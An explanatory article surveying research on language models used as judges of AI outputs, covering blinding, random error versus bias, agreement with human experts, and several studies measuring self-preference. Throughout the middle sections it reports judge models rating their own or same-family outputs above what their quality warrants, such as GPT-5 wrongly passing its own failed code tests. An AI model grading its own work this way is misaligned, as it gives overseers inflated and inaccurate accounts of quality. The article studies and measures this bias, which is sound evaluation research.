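# How far language models can be trusted to judge AI outputs: self-preference, keyword scoring and agreement with human experts

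## What is a language model judge, and how is one checked?

A language model judge, or model judge, is a general-purpose language model that an evaluator asks to score, rank or compare written outputs. The outputs usually come from other AI systems, and the model that wrote an output is called its generator. Evaluators sometimes have a model grade its own outputs alongside those of its competitors. Researchers use model judges to compare chatbots, and companies use them to check AI products that customers already use.

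People use language models as judges because much of what these models write has no single right answer. A simple program can mark a multiple-choice test, but not a travel article or a summary of a clinical note, which can be written well in many different ways. Older automatic measures such as BLEU and ROUGE compare an output's wording with that of a reference text, so they penalise good answers that use different words. Human experts can grade such work, but they are slow and expensive. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a RAND study of five models on four expert-graded benchmarks, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) found that in several cases a model judge was at least as accurate as non-expert human graders and took less than a thousandth of the time and money. This is good evidence for replacing non-experts, but weaker evidence for replacing the experts, whose grades set the standard.

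The label "GPT-class" comes from OpenAI's GPT series but covers general-purpose models from any developer. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 such models from nine providers as judges in the spring of 2026. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with models whose weights anyone can download, such as Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. In *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reviewed 134 studies, in which OpenAI's models were the most frequent judges.

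### Three ways to ask for a judgment

In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes a user asking for three examples of how bond purchases by the US central bank affect daily life. One answer repeats a phrase about the money supply three times, and the other explains effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4, acting as the judge, chose the second answer and gave its reasons. The drawback of this method is that the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of generators, from 15 per question with six generators to 1,225 with 50.

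In scoring, the judge instead reads one answer, say a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, and rates it out of 10. This takes one judgment per answer, however many generators there are. But Zheng and colleagues warn that a single score may miss small differences between answers and may shift when the evaluator changes the judge.

With a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, the judge marks each criterion as met or unmet. A criterion can be as plain as "no commas" or can require a good deal of interpretation. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) used HealthBench, a test of medical chat assistants that has 48,562 distinct criteria, some of them about tone. Some criteria are negative, so an answer that meets them loses points. A rubric shows where an answer gained and lost points, but Dev and colleagues found that breaking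 the criteria into separate judgments gave less accurate scores than giving the judge a single rubric.

An evaluator can also give the judge a reference answer. This matters because a judge can misgrade answers to problems it can solve. Zheng and colleagues gave GPT-4 pairs of answers to ten maths questions, in both orders, and in 14 of 20 trials it passed a wrong answer as correct. When they had GPT-4 solve each problem first and gave it that solution to use while grading, it failed in 3 of 20 trials.

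### Random error, bias and blinding

Random error is the part of a judge's error that changes from one run to the next. Language models normally choose their words partly by chance, to a degree set by a parameter called temperature, so the same judge can return different verdicts on the same answer. Norman and colleagues cite earlier tests in which judges repeated their verdict more than 95% of the time at temperature 0 and as little as 70% at temperature 1. These errors go in both directions, so they largely cancel when many verdicts are averaged. Bias is error that consistently goes in one direction, so averaging does not remove it.

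For *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) constructed 210 short answers to science questions, each with a checklist of ten statements, and so knew exactly which statements each answer contained. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then judged whether each statement was present or absent. On the 180 answers for which it returned usable verdicts, it erred 4.7% of the time. Nearly all the errors were in the answers' favor, because the judge marked 10.4% of the absent statements as present but only 0.1% of the present statements as absent. This raised the average score by about half a point out of ten. Anyone who set a pass mark on those scores would pass too many answers, and scoring more answers would not correct the bias.

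When several copies of one model vote as a jury, the majority vote cannot correct a mistake that every copy makes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that on LLMBar, a benchmark for judges, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for juries of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for juries of MiniMax models. At a correlation of 0.95, five votes carry about as much information as 1.04 independent votes (5 divided by 1 + 4 × 0.95).

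Since repetition does not remove bias, an evaluator has to find and remove its source, or else measure the bias. Blinding is an attempt at removal. The evaluator hides from the judge who wrote each output, typically by calling the answers A and B. Li and colleagues list this among the remedies for judges that prefer the outputs of related models. But blinding hides only the names, and the text's vocabulary, layout, length and habitual phrasing may still give the generator away. A judge might also favour writing like its own without recognising it. A blinded test therefore rules out a preference for a famous name but not self-preference, in which a judge rates its own outputs more favourably than their quality warrants. The stand-in labels can also introduce bias. Zheng and colleagues found that an early version of Claude leaned towards whichever answer was called "Assistant A".

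### Consistency and validity

A judge is consistent if it gives the same verdict when asked the same question again, and valid if its verdicts measure the quality they are meant to measure. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, draw on measurement theory from the social sciences, where a measurement is valid if one can meaningfully interpret its scores in relation to a defined concept. Checking validity therefore includes defining the concept. A good summary for a doctor who will act on it differs from a good summary for readers of book reviews, and a judge could measure one well and the other badly.

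A judge can be highly consistent and still judge poorly. Of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, had the highest repeatability, at 0.992 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But when they showed it each pair of answers in both orders, it favored the answer in one position about 69% of the time, whereas an unbiased judge would favor each position half the time.

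Some consistency statistics do not measure how accurate the judge is. Zhu computed the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, a standard measure of how consistent a test's items are with one another, and got 0.5223 from the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 from the true ones. In simulations with the error rate fixed at the judge's 4.7%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending on how much the answers varied in quality. The 0.52 therefore mostly reflects the answers rather than the judge's accuracy. Zhu could say how often the judge erred, and in which direction, only because the right verdicts were known in advance.

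### Right answers and human opinions

Code can determine the right verdict on some outputs. A few lines can show whether a text contains a comma, and a unit test can show whether a program returns the correct value. Pombal and colleagues used criteria of both kinds, so any disagreement with the reference counted as the judge's mistake. No program can establish whether medical advice struck the right tone, so in such cases researchers usually compare the judge with people. When they disagree, the judge may be wrong, the person may be wrong, or the question may be one on which reasonable people differ.

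The two checks can give very different pictures of the same judge. Norman and colleagues ran their 21 models on MT-Bench, where the labels record human preferences, and on JudgeBench, where they record objective correctness. Llama 3.3 70B and Claude Opus 4.6 came out almost level on the first, matching 84.1% and 84.8% of the human labels. On the second they scored 66.4% and 95.6%. Someone who had seen only the first result would have had no reason to pay for the stronger judge. (These are raw percentages, which include agreement that would arise by chance.)

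Researchers also vary in how carefully they collect human opinions. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 284 papers that used people to evaluate long-form text, and found that only around half included the guidelines their raters worked from or justified the qualities they asked about. Without a record of what the raters were trying to rate, it is hard to say what a judge that agrees with them has matched.

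### The 2023 study that made the practice popular

Much of the confidence in model judges comes from a June 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues. They wrote 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, maths and coding, and called the set MT-Bench. Six models answered them, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, an early Meta model not trained as an assistant. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared pairs of answers, casting about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 also compared answers to the same questions. It judged each pair in both orders, and an answer counted as the winner only if GPT-4 chose it both times.

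The study defined agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen raters give the same verdict on a randomly chosen question. On the first turn, GPT-4 and a human agreed 85% of the time, while two humans agreed 81% of the time. Those figures leave out ties, so random choice would score 50%. When the study included ties, and counted GPT-4's verdicts as ties if they changed with the order of the answers, agreement was 66% between GPT-4 and humans and 63% between humans. Random choice would then score 33%.

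GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, which was a striking result for 2023, but it shows less than its reputation suggests. Leaving out ties removed over a third of the votes (859 of 1,343 remained), presumably the closer calls. Agreement also rose from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better, so a set of models with wide gaps in quality produces a high average. Zheng and colleagues counted their raters as experts because they were more skilled than typical crowd workers, but agreement with graduate students on general questions is weaker evidence than agreement with, say, physicians on medical advice.

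When a rater's choice differed from GPT-4's, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's judgment. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. GPT-4 may have noticed things the raters had missed, or its fluent explanations may have been persuasive whether or not they were right. The study was not designed to separate these two possibilities.

The 85% figure has changed little since. In tests by Norman and colleagues, the 21 newer judges matched between 78.8% and 85.1% of MT-Bench's human labels, excluding ties, although the same judges ranged from 64.5% to 96.4% on JudgeBench. The most likely explanation is that disagreement among the human raters limits the score, and that MT-Bench can no longer be used to distinguish good judges from very good ones.

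### How widely judges are used

Model judges became a standard research tool in about three years. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 conference papers on text generation, and checked a sample by hand. Fewer than 1% of the papers from before 2023 used a model judge. In 2025, 46% used one, while 43% used human evaluation. Papers with a model judge were somewhat more likely than others to include human evaluation as well, so judges are not simply replacing people. But only 254 of the 679 papers that used a judge (37%) reported checking it against human ratings.

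The practice has also spread beyond that field. Chehbouni and colleagues note that it has reached the social sciences. In July 2026 the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, described automated evaluations, which often use a language model as the grader, as "increasingly central" to how organisations measure AI capabilities.

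Companies that use a model judge tend to combine it with human review. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed teams with AI agents in pilot or full use. Of the 31 that answered the question about evaluation, 52% used a model judge and 74% used human checking. Every interviewed team that used a model judge also used human review. In some cases, experts reviewed the low-confidence verdicts and a random sample of the rest. A larger survey from late 2025, LangChain's *State of Agent Engineering*, gives similar figures of 53% for model judges and 60% for human review, though LangChain sells tools for this work and its respondents are not a random sample.

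Model judges are widely used, but direct checks on them are patchy, so any score they give raises three questions. The first is whose answers the judge favours, and in particular whether it favours its own when it isn't told who wrote each one. The second is what it gives credit for, since an answer can mention the right consideration without using it. The third is whether experts in the subject would have reached the same verdict, given how often they disagree among themselves.

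## Do judges favour their own answers when authorship is hidden?

The simplest way to find out whether a judge favours its own answers is to mix them with other models' answers, remove the names and see where the judge ranks its own. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford study of medical questions, tested eight models this way. Each model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models ranked them.

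All 620 questions came from clinical practice, submitted by US physicians in 30 specialties to OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians. Eight models, two each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Alibaba's Qwen series, answered every question and then judged the answers. Each judge read all eight answers to a question at once, in random order and without model names. It scored each answer from 0 to 5 on accuracy, clinical utility, source quality, verifiability and completeness, then ranked the eight from best to worst, with no ties. The ranking did not have to follow the scores, and judges were instructed not to guess which model had written each answer. This produced 4,960 rankings, one per judge per question.

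### Three measures of self-preference

The study's main measure, Answer Rank Bias, is the average rank that the other judges give an answer minus the rank given by the model that wrote it. Suppose GPT-5.6 Sol answers a question about a drug interaction, and the seven other judges rank that answer 3rd, 4th, 5th, 5th, 5th, 6th and 7th, which averages to 5th. If Sol ranks it 2nd, the bias is 5 − 2 = +3 places. A strong answer does not get a positive value just for being strong, because the other judges would rank it highly too.

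Answer Score Bias makes the same comparison using rubric scores. It takes the average score an answer receives from the judge that wrote it and subtracts the outside judges' average score. Own-Answer Win Rate uses only the judge's own rankings. It treats each ranking as seven contests, one between the judge's answer and each competitor, and gives the share that the judge's answer wins.

Across all judges and questions, the average Answer Rank Bias was +1.22 places (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). An answer in a list of eight can move at most seven places, so this is about 17% of the possible range. The two columns of average ranks in the table below are calculated from the study's win rates and rank biases.

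| Judge | Its own average rank for its answers | Outside judges' average rank | Answer Rank Bias | Answer Score Bias | Own-Answer Win Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1.7 | 4.7 | +2.94 | +0.32 | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.4 | 3.7 | +2.22 | −0.75 | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 2.8 | 4.1 | +1.24 | +0.67 | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | +0.97 | +0.02 | 99.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 5.9 | 6.6 | +0.73 | +0.64 | 30.2% |
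| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.0 | 4.7 | +0.68 | +0.55 | 56.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.8 | 4.5 | +0.65 | −0.09 | 59.8% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.7 | 7.0 | +0.32 | 0.00 | 18.8% |

The outside judges ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers in the middle of the field, while Sol ranked them near the top. A benchmark that used Sol as its only judge would therefore rank Sol much higher than one that used any of the other judges. This is a practical concern in medicine, where OpenAI's models are the most common judges.

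The size of the bias also depends on how far a judge's own answers can rise in the ranking. The outside judges placed Claude Opus 5's answers 2nd on average, so Opus could not have shown a bias much above +1.0, and it showed +0.97. Qwen 3.8 27B could have raised its own answers by six places but raised them by only about a third of a place. The figures are good evidence that Qwen 3.8 27B favours itself only slightly, but they don't show that Opus is more impartial than Gemini 3.7 Flash.

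### Why a judge's own win rate misleads

A judge's win rate for its own answers reflects both self-preference and the quality of those answers. Opus had the highest rate, ranking its own answer above 99.4% of competitors, but the outside judges' rankings imply about 86% for the same answers, so most of that figure reflects answers that the whole panel liked. The Qwen models' low win rates mask self-preference. Qwen 3.5 122B ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors, but the outside judges' rankings imply about 20%, so it overrated answers that were weak.

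A second experiment shows this more clearly because the quality of the answers changed while the judges stayed the same. The eight models played the doctor in 200 scenarios from medical teaching cases, with a Mistral model playing the patient. Each conversation ran to eight turns, and the judges also ranked versions cut off after two, four and six turns. The panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B first of the eight models after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate when judging its own answers fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its Answer Rank Bias fell only from +0.62 to +0.41.

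The same problem arises when measuring whether judges favour models from their own family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested this with older open-weight models from four families. It first compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. On this measure, Qwen looked strongly biased, at 16 percentage points, and Yi, a family from the Chinese company 01.AI, looked almost neutral. But the measure correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the families' answers. When the study instead held the answers fixed and compared judges, as Answer Rank Bias does, Qwen and Yi were equally biased, at 7.6 points each. Judges from all four families favoured their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 points.

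Answer Score Bias also holds the answer fixed, but its weakness is different: it cannot separate a judge's overall strictness from its leniency towards its own answers. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers three quarters of a point lower than the outside judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of competitors. Terra is probably a strict marker that is less strict with itself. Ranks avoid this problem because every judge has the same eight to assign.

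### Family, rubric, names and length

The preference extends to related models. On average, judges ranked the two answers from their own model family 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. Ansari and colleagues caution that this average includes each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it does not isolate a preference for the sibling model. But if judges had favoured only their own answers, including the sibling's answers would have roughly halved the average, to about 0.6. It did not fall, which suggests that judges favour the sibling almost as much as themselves. The result from Awuni and colleagues fits this reading, because none of their judges graded its own output.

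The rubric might cause the bias by rewarding a style that some models share. To test this, the Stanford researchers had the judges rank the answers to 100 of the questions on overall quality, with no criteria. The bias was +1.26 places, almost the same as with the rubric. Seven of the eight judges still clearly favoured their own answers. The exception was again Qwen 3.8 27B, whose smaller estimate of +0.16 could have been chance. Removing the rubric mostly reshuffled answers of similar quality. The rankings with and without it agreed on which of any two answers was better 91.5% of the time, but gave the same order of all eight only 16.1% of the time.

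The judges also reassessed the answers to 200 questions with each answer labelled with the name of its generator. Self-preference fell slightly, from +1.24 to +1.15 places on the same questions. Opus was the only individual judge to show a reduction that remained statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Whether judges can see the names therefore has very little effect on self-preference in this setting.

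Other labels can have a larger effect. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, asked ten models to rate selections of story elements, each labelled as either "your own selection" or another language model's. All ten gave higher ratings when told the selection was their own, by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale on average, whether or not the label was true. A model may not recognise a name such as "GPT-5.6 Sol" as its own, but "your own" is explicit. The tasks also differ, since these judges rated one selection at a time and the medical judges ranked eight answers together.

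The strongest evidence against the medical result comes from the blinded half of the same experiment. Each model had picked 20 items from a shared list of 200 ready-made sentences, so the selections contained none of the models' own prose. Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average. But once the researchers accounted for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores, the preference was essentially zero (+0.003 points). Blind self-preference may therefore depend on something in the writing, such as a familiar style.

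Ansari and colleagues found little sign that the bias depends on the specialty. It was positive in every specialty, from +0.91 places in radiology to +1.54 in family medicine, but differences of that size could easily arise by chance. In the conversations, the average bias was between +0.53 and +0.62 at all four lengths, about half the figure for single answers, with no clear trend as the conversations grew longer.

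Length strongly affected the rankings, which is a problem for anyone who uses them, but it does not explain why judges prefer their own answers. Doubling an answer's length was associated with a rank 1.31 places better, even after the researchers adjusted for the question, judge, generator and order of presentation. A preference for long answers that all judges share cannot produce Answer Rank Bias, because each answer is the same length for every judge. Length also had no consistent effect on self-preference. When a model's answers were longer than usual for it, the model favoured them less on single questions but more in the conversations.

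### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues could count judges' mistakes, whereas the Stanford study could only compare judges with each other. They used 12 models as both generators and judges on two benchmarks where code determines the right verdict, IFEval and LiveCodeBench. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as avoiding commas. They took 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests from LiveCodeBench, and the judge had to say whether a program would pass each test.

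Their measure, which this section calls the overestimation ratio, uses only the criteria that an output has failed. The judge's overestimation rate is the share of these that it wrongly marks as met. The ratio is this rate for the judge's own outputs, divided by its average rate for the outputs of unrelated models (those outside its own family). A judge that is equally lenient with all models has a ratio of 1, and a judge that is more lenient with itself has a higher one.

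On LiveCodeBench, OpenAI's GPT-5 had a ratio of about 20. Its own programs failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly passed 128 of them, or 38%, compared with an average of 1.9% of failed tests for unrelated models' programs. The ratio is so high because the second rate is so low. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick wrongly passed 78% of its own failed tests and 58% of other models', a gap of 20 percentage points. That is more than half of GPT-5's 36-point gap, but Maverick's ratio is only 1.34. GPT-5's 128 mistakes did not greatly inflate its score, because its programs rarely failed and the mistakes were only about 2% of all the tests.

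The next table gives the ratios for the largest judge from each of the five families. The panel column shows the result when all five voted on each LiveCodeBench test and the majority verdict replaced the individual judge's.

| Judge | IFEval | LiveCodeBench | LiveCodeBench, panel of five | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.47 | 20.15 | 4.18 | 1.54 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.98 | 1.78 | 1.29 | 0.93 |
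| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.12 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.41 | 1.10 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 1.12 |

The evidence from IFEval is weak. Eleven of the 12 judges had ratios above 1, but the difference was statistically clear for only two, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3 235B. GPT-5's ratio is based on seven mistakes over 32 failed instructions, with a confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53. The evidence from LiveCodeBench is stronger, with eight of the 12 ratios clearly above 1. It also shows that judges can favour models from their own family. GPT-5 was about 12 times as likely to mark failed tests as passed for GPT-oss-120B, which is from the same family, as for unrelated models. Objective criteria evidently do not remove the problem, although some of it may arise because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot.

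On HealthBench, where many criteria call for interpretation, the researchers had no program to determine the right verdicts, so they used the majority vote of five models. Six of the 12 judges were clearly more lenient with themselves than with unrelated models, and four were clearly stricter. Relative to how it treated models in general, GPT-5 gave itself between four and five extra points out of 100, and the small Gemma 3 4B nearly 11. Leading models' scores can differ by less than that. The reference vote included GPT-oss-120B, which, like GPT-5, is an OpenAI model. This probably hid some of GPT-5's bias, since its ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 when the researchers removed GPT-oss-120B from the vote.

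On IFEval, self-preference was considerably stronger when judges compared two outputs directly than when they checked criteria or gave a score. The Stanford judges saw eight answers side by side, so they may have shown more self-preference than they would have if they had scored each answer separately.

Panels of judges partly reduced self-preference. On LiveCodeBench, the majority vote clearly lowered the ratio for four of the five members, and GPT-5's fell from 20.15 to 4.18. On IFEval, the reductions were too small to distinguish from chance. A vote dilutes each judge's self-preference, but even judges from different families share some mistakes. Pombal and colleagues found these shared mistakes in tests that every generator had failed, where the judges agreed with each other more than chance would predict. The correct verdict on all of those tests was "failed", so the extra agreement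 could only come from judges wrongly passing the same ones.

Part of the original ratio of 20 probably reflects bugs that are hard for any judge to find, since a ratio of 4.18 remained under the panel. GPT-5 had only one of the five votes, so the panel could pass one of GPT-5's failed tests only if at least two other models also passed it, and those models had no reason to favour GPT-5.

### How far outside judges can settle the matter

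Ansari and colleagues published before completing their blinded physician review, so their results show how the judges differ from one another but not which is right. A judge that ranks its own answer above the panel's average might have credited a real strength that the others missed. This seems unlikely to explain the effect in all eight judges, but it could explain part of it in any one of them.

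The outside judges also favour their own answers, which pushes the other answers down in a ranking without ties. If all eight judges do this equally, about an eighth of the measured bias comes from this displacement. The sibling model lowers the measured bias, since it counts as an outside judge and probably shares the preference. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, avoided both problems by using trained human annotators as the reference. They found that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own outputs higher than the human scores warranted, while the smaller Llama 3 8B scored its own lower.

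Feng, Patel and colleagues, who released the medical study's 620 questions, also ran the nearest thing to a physician check on it. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), 149 physicians compared pairs of unlabelled answers from GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenEvidence. The three general-purpose models then judged the same pairs. The physicians placed GPT-5.5 last on all five criteria, but GPT-5.5 strongly favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy and clinical utility. Its rankings had an average correlation of −0.20 with the physicians', compared with 0.27 for Claude's and 0.47 for Gemini's, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

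This supports the finding that OpenAI's judges show the strongest self-preference, and here the disagreement is with physicians, not just other models. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a correlation over only four systems is coarse. GPT-5.5's answers were also shorter in 83% of its comparisons, and the physicians, like the model judges, tended to prefer longer answers. A panel of the three judges had a correlation of −0.07, better than GPT-5.5's alone but worse than Claude's or Gemini's.

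The Stanford study also tested older models than those now used as judges. *SeenRef* (2026), a November paper on measuring how well models imitate a writer's style, used Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, all newer than any model in the Stanford study. Bias varied so much between that study's judges, even between two models from one company, that its figures are a poor guide to how biased any particular newer model is. Each model also answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers once in each condition, so the study gives no measure of how much its results would change if it were repeated.

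Even a perfectly measured gap between a judge and the panel could come from the judge's general taste rather than self-preference. A judge that likes short answers that open with a recommendation, and writes that way itself, will rank its own answers higher than other judges do, but it would do the same for anyone who wrote like that. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two in a study of 20 models. They took pairs of answers of nearly equal quality and measured how often a judge chose its own, then subtracted a baseline from pairs that did not include the judge's answers. Several of the most capable models still showed a marked preference for their own answers. Answer Rank Bias has no such baseline, so some of the +1.22 places may reflect general taste.

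## How much of that preference is bias?

A judge's preference for its own answers is bias only to the extent that it remains after accounting for two other explanations. The judge's answer may be better. The judge may also be wrong for reasons unrelated to authorship, since a model that cannot answer a question often cannot grade answers to it either, and it might have accepted another model's wrong answer just as easily.

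### When the judge's answer is better

Questions with checkable answers show most directly whether a judge is right to prefer its own answers. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 judges from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on maths problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge (MMLU) and short programming exercises (MBPP+). Each judge compared its own answers with those of the same seven opponents, in both orders. Judges that answered better tended to choose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 across the three tasks, and they also judged more accurately.

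The researchers then looked only at questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct. On MATH500, when Qwen2.5 72B chose its own answer, that answer was correct 97% of the time, so nearly all of its self-preference on those questions was justified.

But on questions that it got wrong and its opponent got right, the same judge still chose its own answer 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% on MMLU. Most of its votes for itself could still be correct because it was rarely wrong. Suppose it answers 95 questions correctly and five incorrectly, and votes for itself on 93 of the 95 and four of the five. Then 93 of its 97 votes for itself (96%) are correct, but it has missed four of its five mistakes (80%). Those four votes would barely change a benchmark score, but they would matter a lot to someone using the judge to catch its own errors.

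Most writing tasks have no answer that a program can check, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the majority verdict of three other models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3) as the reference. Its DBG score is the share of comparisons that a judge awards to itself, minus the share that the reference awards to it. On AlpacaEval, a set of everyday instructions, Qwen2.5 72B awarded itself 52.3% of its comparisons with Llama 3.1 70B, while the reference awarded it 54.5%. Its score was therefore −2.2 percentage points, so if anything Qwen slightly underrated its own answers. Llama awarded Qwen only 50.0%, so comparing the two models' verdicts without the reference would have made Qwen look slightly biased toward itself.

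Small judges did much worse. Against the same Llama model, the DBG score was 41.7 percentage points for Qwen2.5 0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5 14B, and Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded that larger models are less biased. The 2.1-point gap is hard to interpret because the reference is imperfect. When human annotators compared 100 pairs of answers, they agreed with the reference on 74, while random choices in the same proportions would agree on about 54. They also gave the stronger model a win rate three points lower than the reference did. The 41.7-point gap is too large to be explained by errors in the reference, but it may not be self-preference.

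### When the judge cannot tell

A judge that decides by coin toss has no preference for itself, but it still picks its own answer in half of all comparisons. If its answers deserve to win only 8% of them, its DBG score is 42 points.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control to separate this kind of incompetence from self-preference. Their starting point is the judge's vote for itself, meaning the probability it assigns to choosing its own answer over an opponent's. They split the questions by which answer deserved to win, according to a program or a set of reference judges. This gives three quantities:

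- Acc is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one.
- LSP, or legitimate self-preference, is the judge's average vote for itself on those questions.
- ILSP, or illegitimate self-preference, is its average vote for itself on the rest.

The judge's overall bias is then:

Bias = (1 − Acc) × ILSP − Acc × (1 − LSP)

The first term is the share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and the second is the share in which it rejects its own answer when it is better. If Acc is 0.6, ILSP is 0.4 and LSP is 0.9, the bias is 0.4 × 0.4 − 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.10. The judge's own answer is better in 60% of comparisons, but the judge picks it in 70%.

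The two kinds of error can cancel out. If the LSP in this example were 0.73 instead of 0.9, the bias would be almost zero, even though the judge would still give its own worse answers just as much credit. Roytburg and colleagues therefore base their test on ILSP alone.

For each question on which the judge's answer deserved to lose, they replace that answer with another model's answer that also deserved to lose to the same opponent, then have the judge vote again. This removes the judge's own answer while keeping the question equally hard. Suppose the judge gives the substitute a vote of 0.35. Its vote for its own losing answers was 0.40, so only 0.05 is a self-effect, because the judge would have given the other 0.35 to another model's losing answer too. These questions make up 40% of the total, so the self-effect accounts for two of the 16 percentage points of undeserved credit in the judge's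 overall vote for itself.

The researchers applied this control to the set-ups of four earlier studies, including both Chen studies, using 16 models and nine datasets. The table shows some of the results. The self-effect is the vote for the judge's own losing answers minus the vote for the substitutes.

| Judge | Task | Vote for own losing answers | Vote for substitutes | Self-effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
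| Qwen2.5 0.5B | AlpacaEval | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 |
| Gemma 2 27B | MATH500 | 42.7% | 41.3% | +1.4 |
| GPT-4 | XSum news summaries | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |
| Llama 4 Scout | QuALITY reading comprehension | 35.3% | 28.8% | +6.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 |

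The self-effect disappears or reverses in the top four rows, and remains and is statistically clear in the bottom four. The votes are probabilities, so they can't be compared with the 86% above, which counts final verdicts. Qwen2.5 0.5B is very close to the coin-tossing judge. It gave losing answers about half the vote whoever wrote them, so we can infer almost nothing about self-preference from its DBG score of 41.7.

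On MMLU, the self-effect rose steadily with size in the Qwen2.5 family, from 2.8 points for the 3B model to 19.3 for the 72B. This reverses the conclusion that larger models are less biased, at least for questions they get wrong. It also fits the high rate at which Qwen2.5 72B chose its own wrong answers in the other Chen study. The effect also varied by task, as seven of 11 judges kept a clear self-effect on MMLU but only two of the same 11 did on MATH500.

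### The 89.6% figure

Roytburg and colleagues give 89.6% as their main result in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, but they describe it inconsistently. In the introduction, it is the share of measured self-preference that evaluator uncertainty accounts for, and the conclusion likewise gives the remainder as 10.4%. In the published version's abstract, the 89.6% refers to the results that stay statistically significant, which suggests nearly the opposite. In the conference's lay summary, it is the share of reported instances in which true self-preference is absent.

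The detailed results support the introduction. Subtracting the vote for the substitutes reduces the undeserved vote by about 90% on average across the 50 combinations of judge and task that don't involve news summaries. The lay summary's version cannot be right, because 28 of the 54 combinations, including those with news summaries, still show a clear self-effect.

It would be a mistake to discount a particular judge's measured self-preference by the average of 90%. That average includes judges that preferred the substitutes, which count as reductions of more than 100%, such as 167% for Llama 3.2 3B on MMLU. For Gemma 2 9B on AlpacaEval, the reduction was only 47%, so about half of its undeserved vote came from favoring its own output.

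### How good is the substitute?

The control assumes that the two losing answers are equally bad. The researchers know only that both deserved to lose to the same opponent, so one may be much worse than the other. This could help explain the results for news summaries, where GPT-4's substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and may have been better than its own summaries even when they lost.

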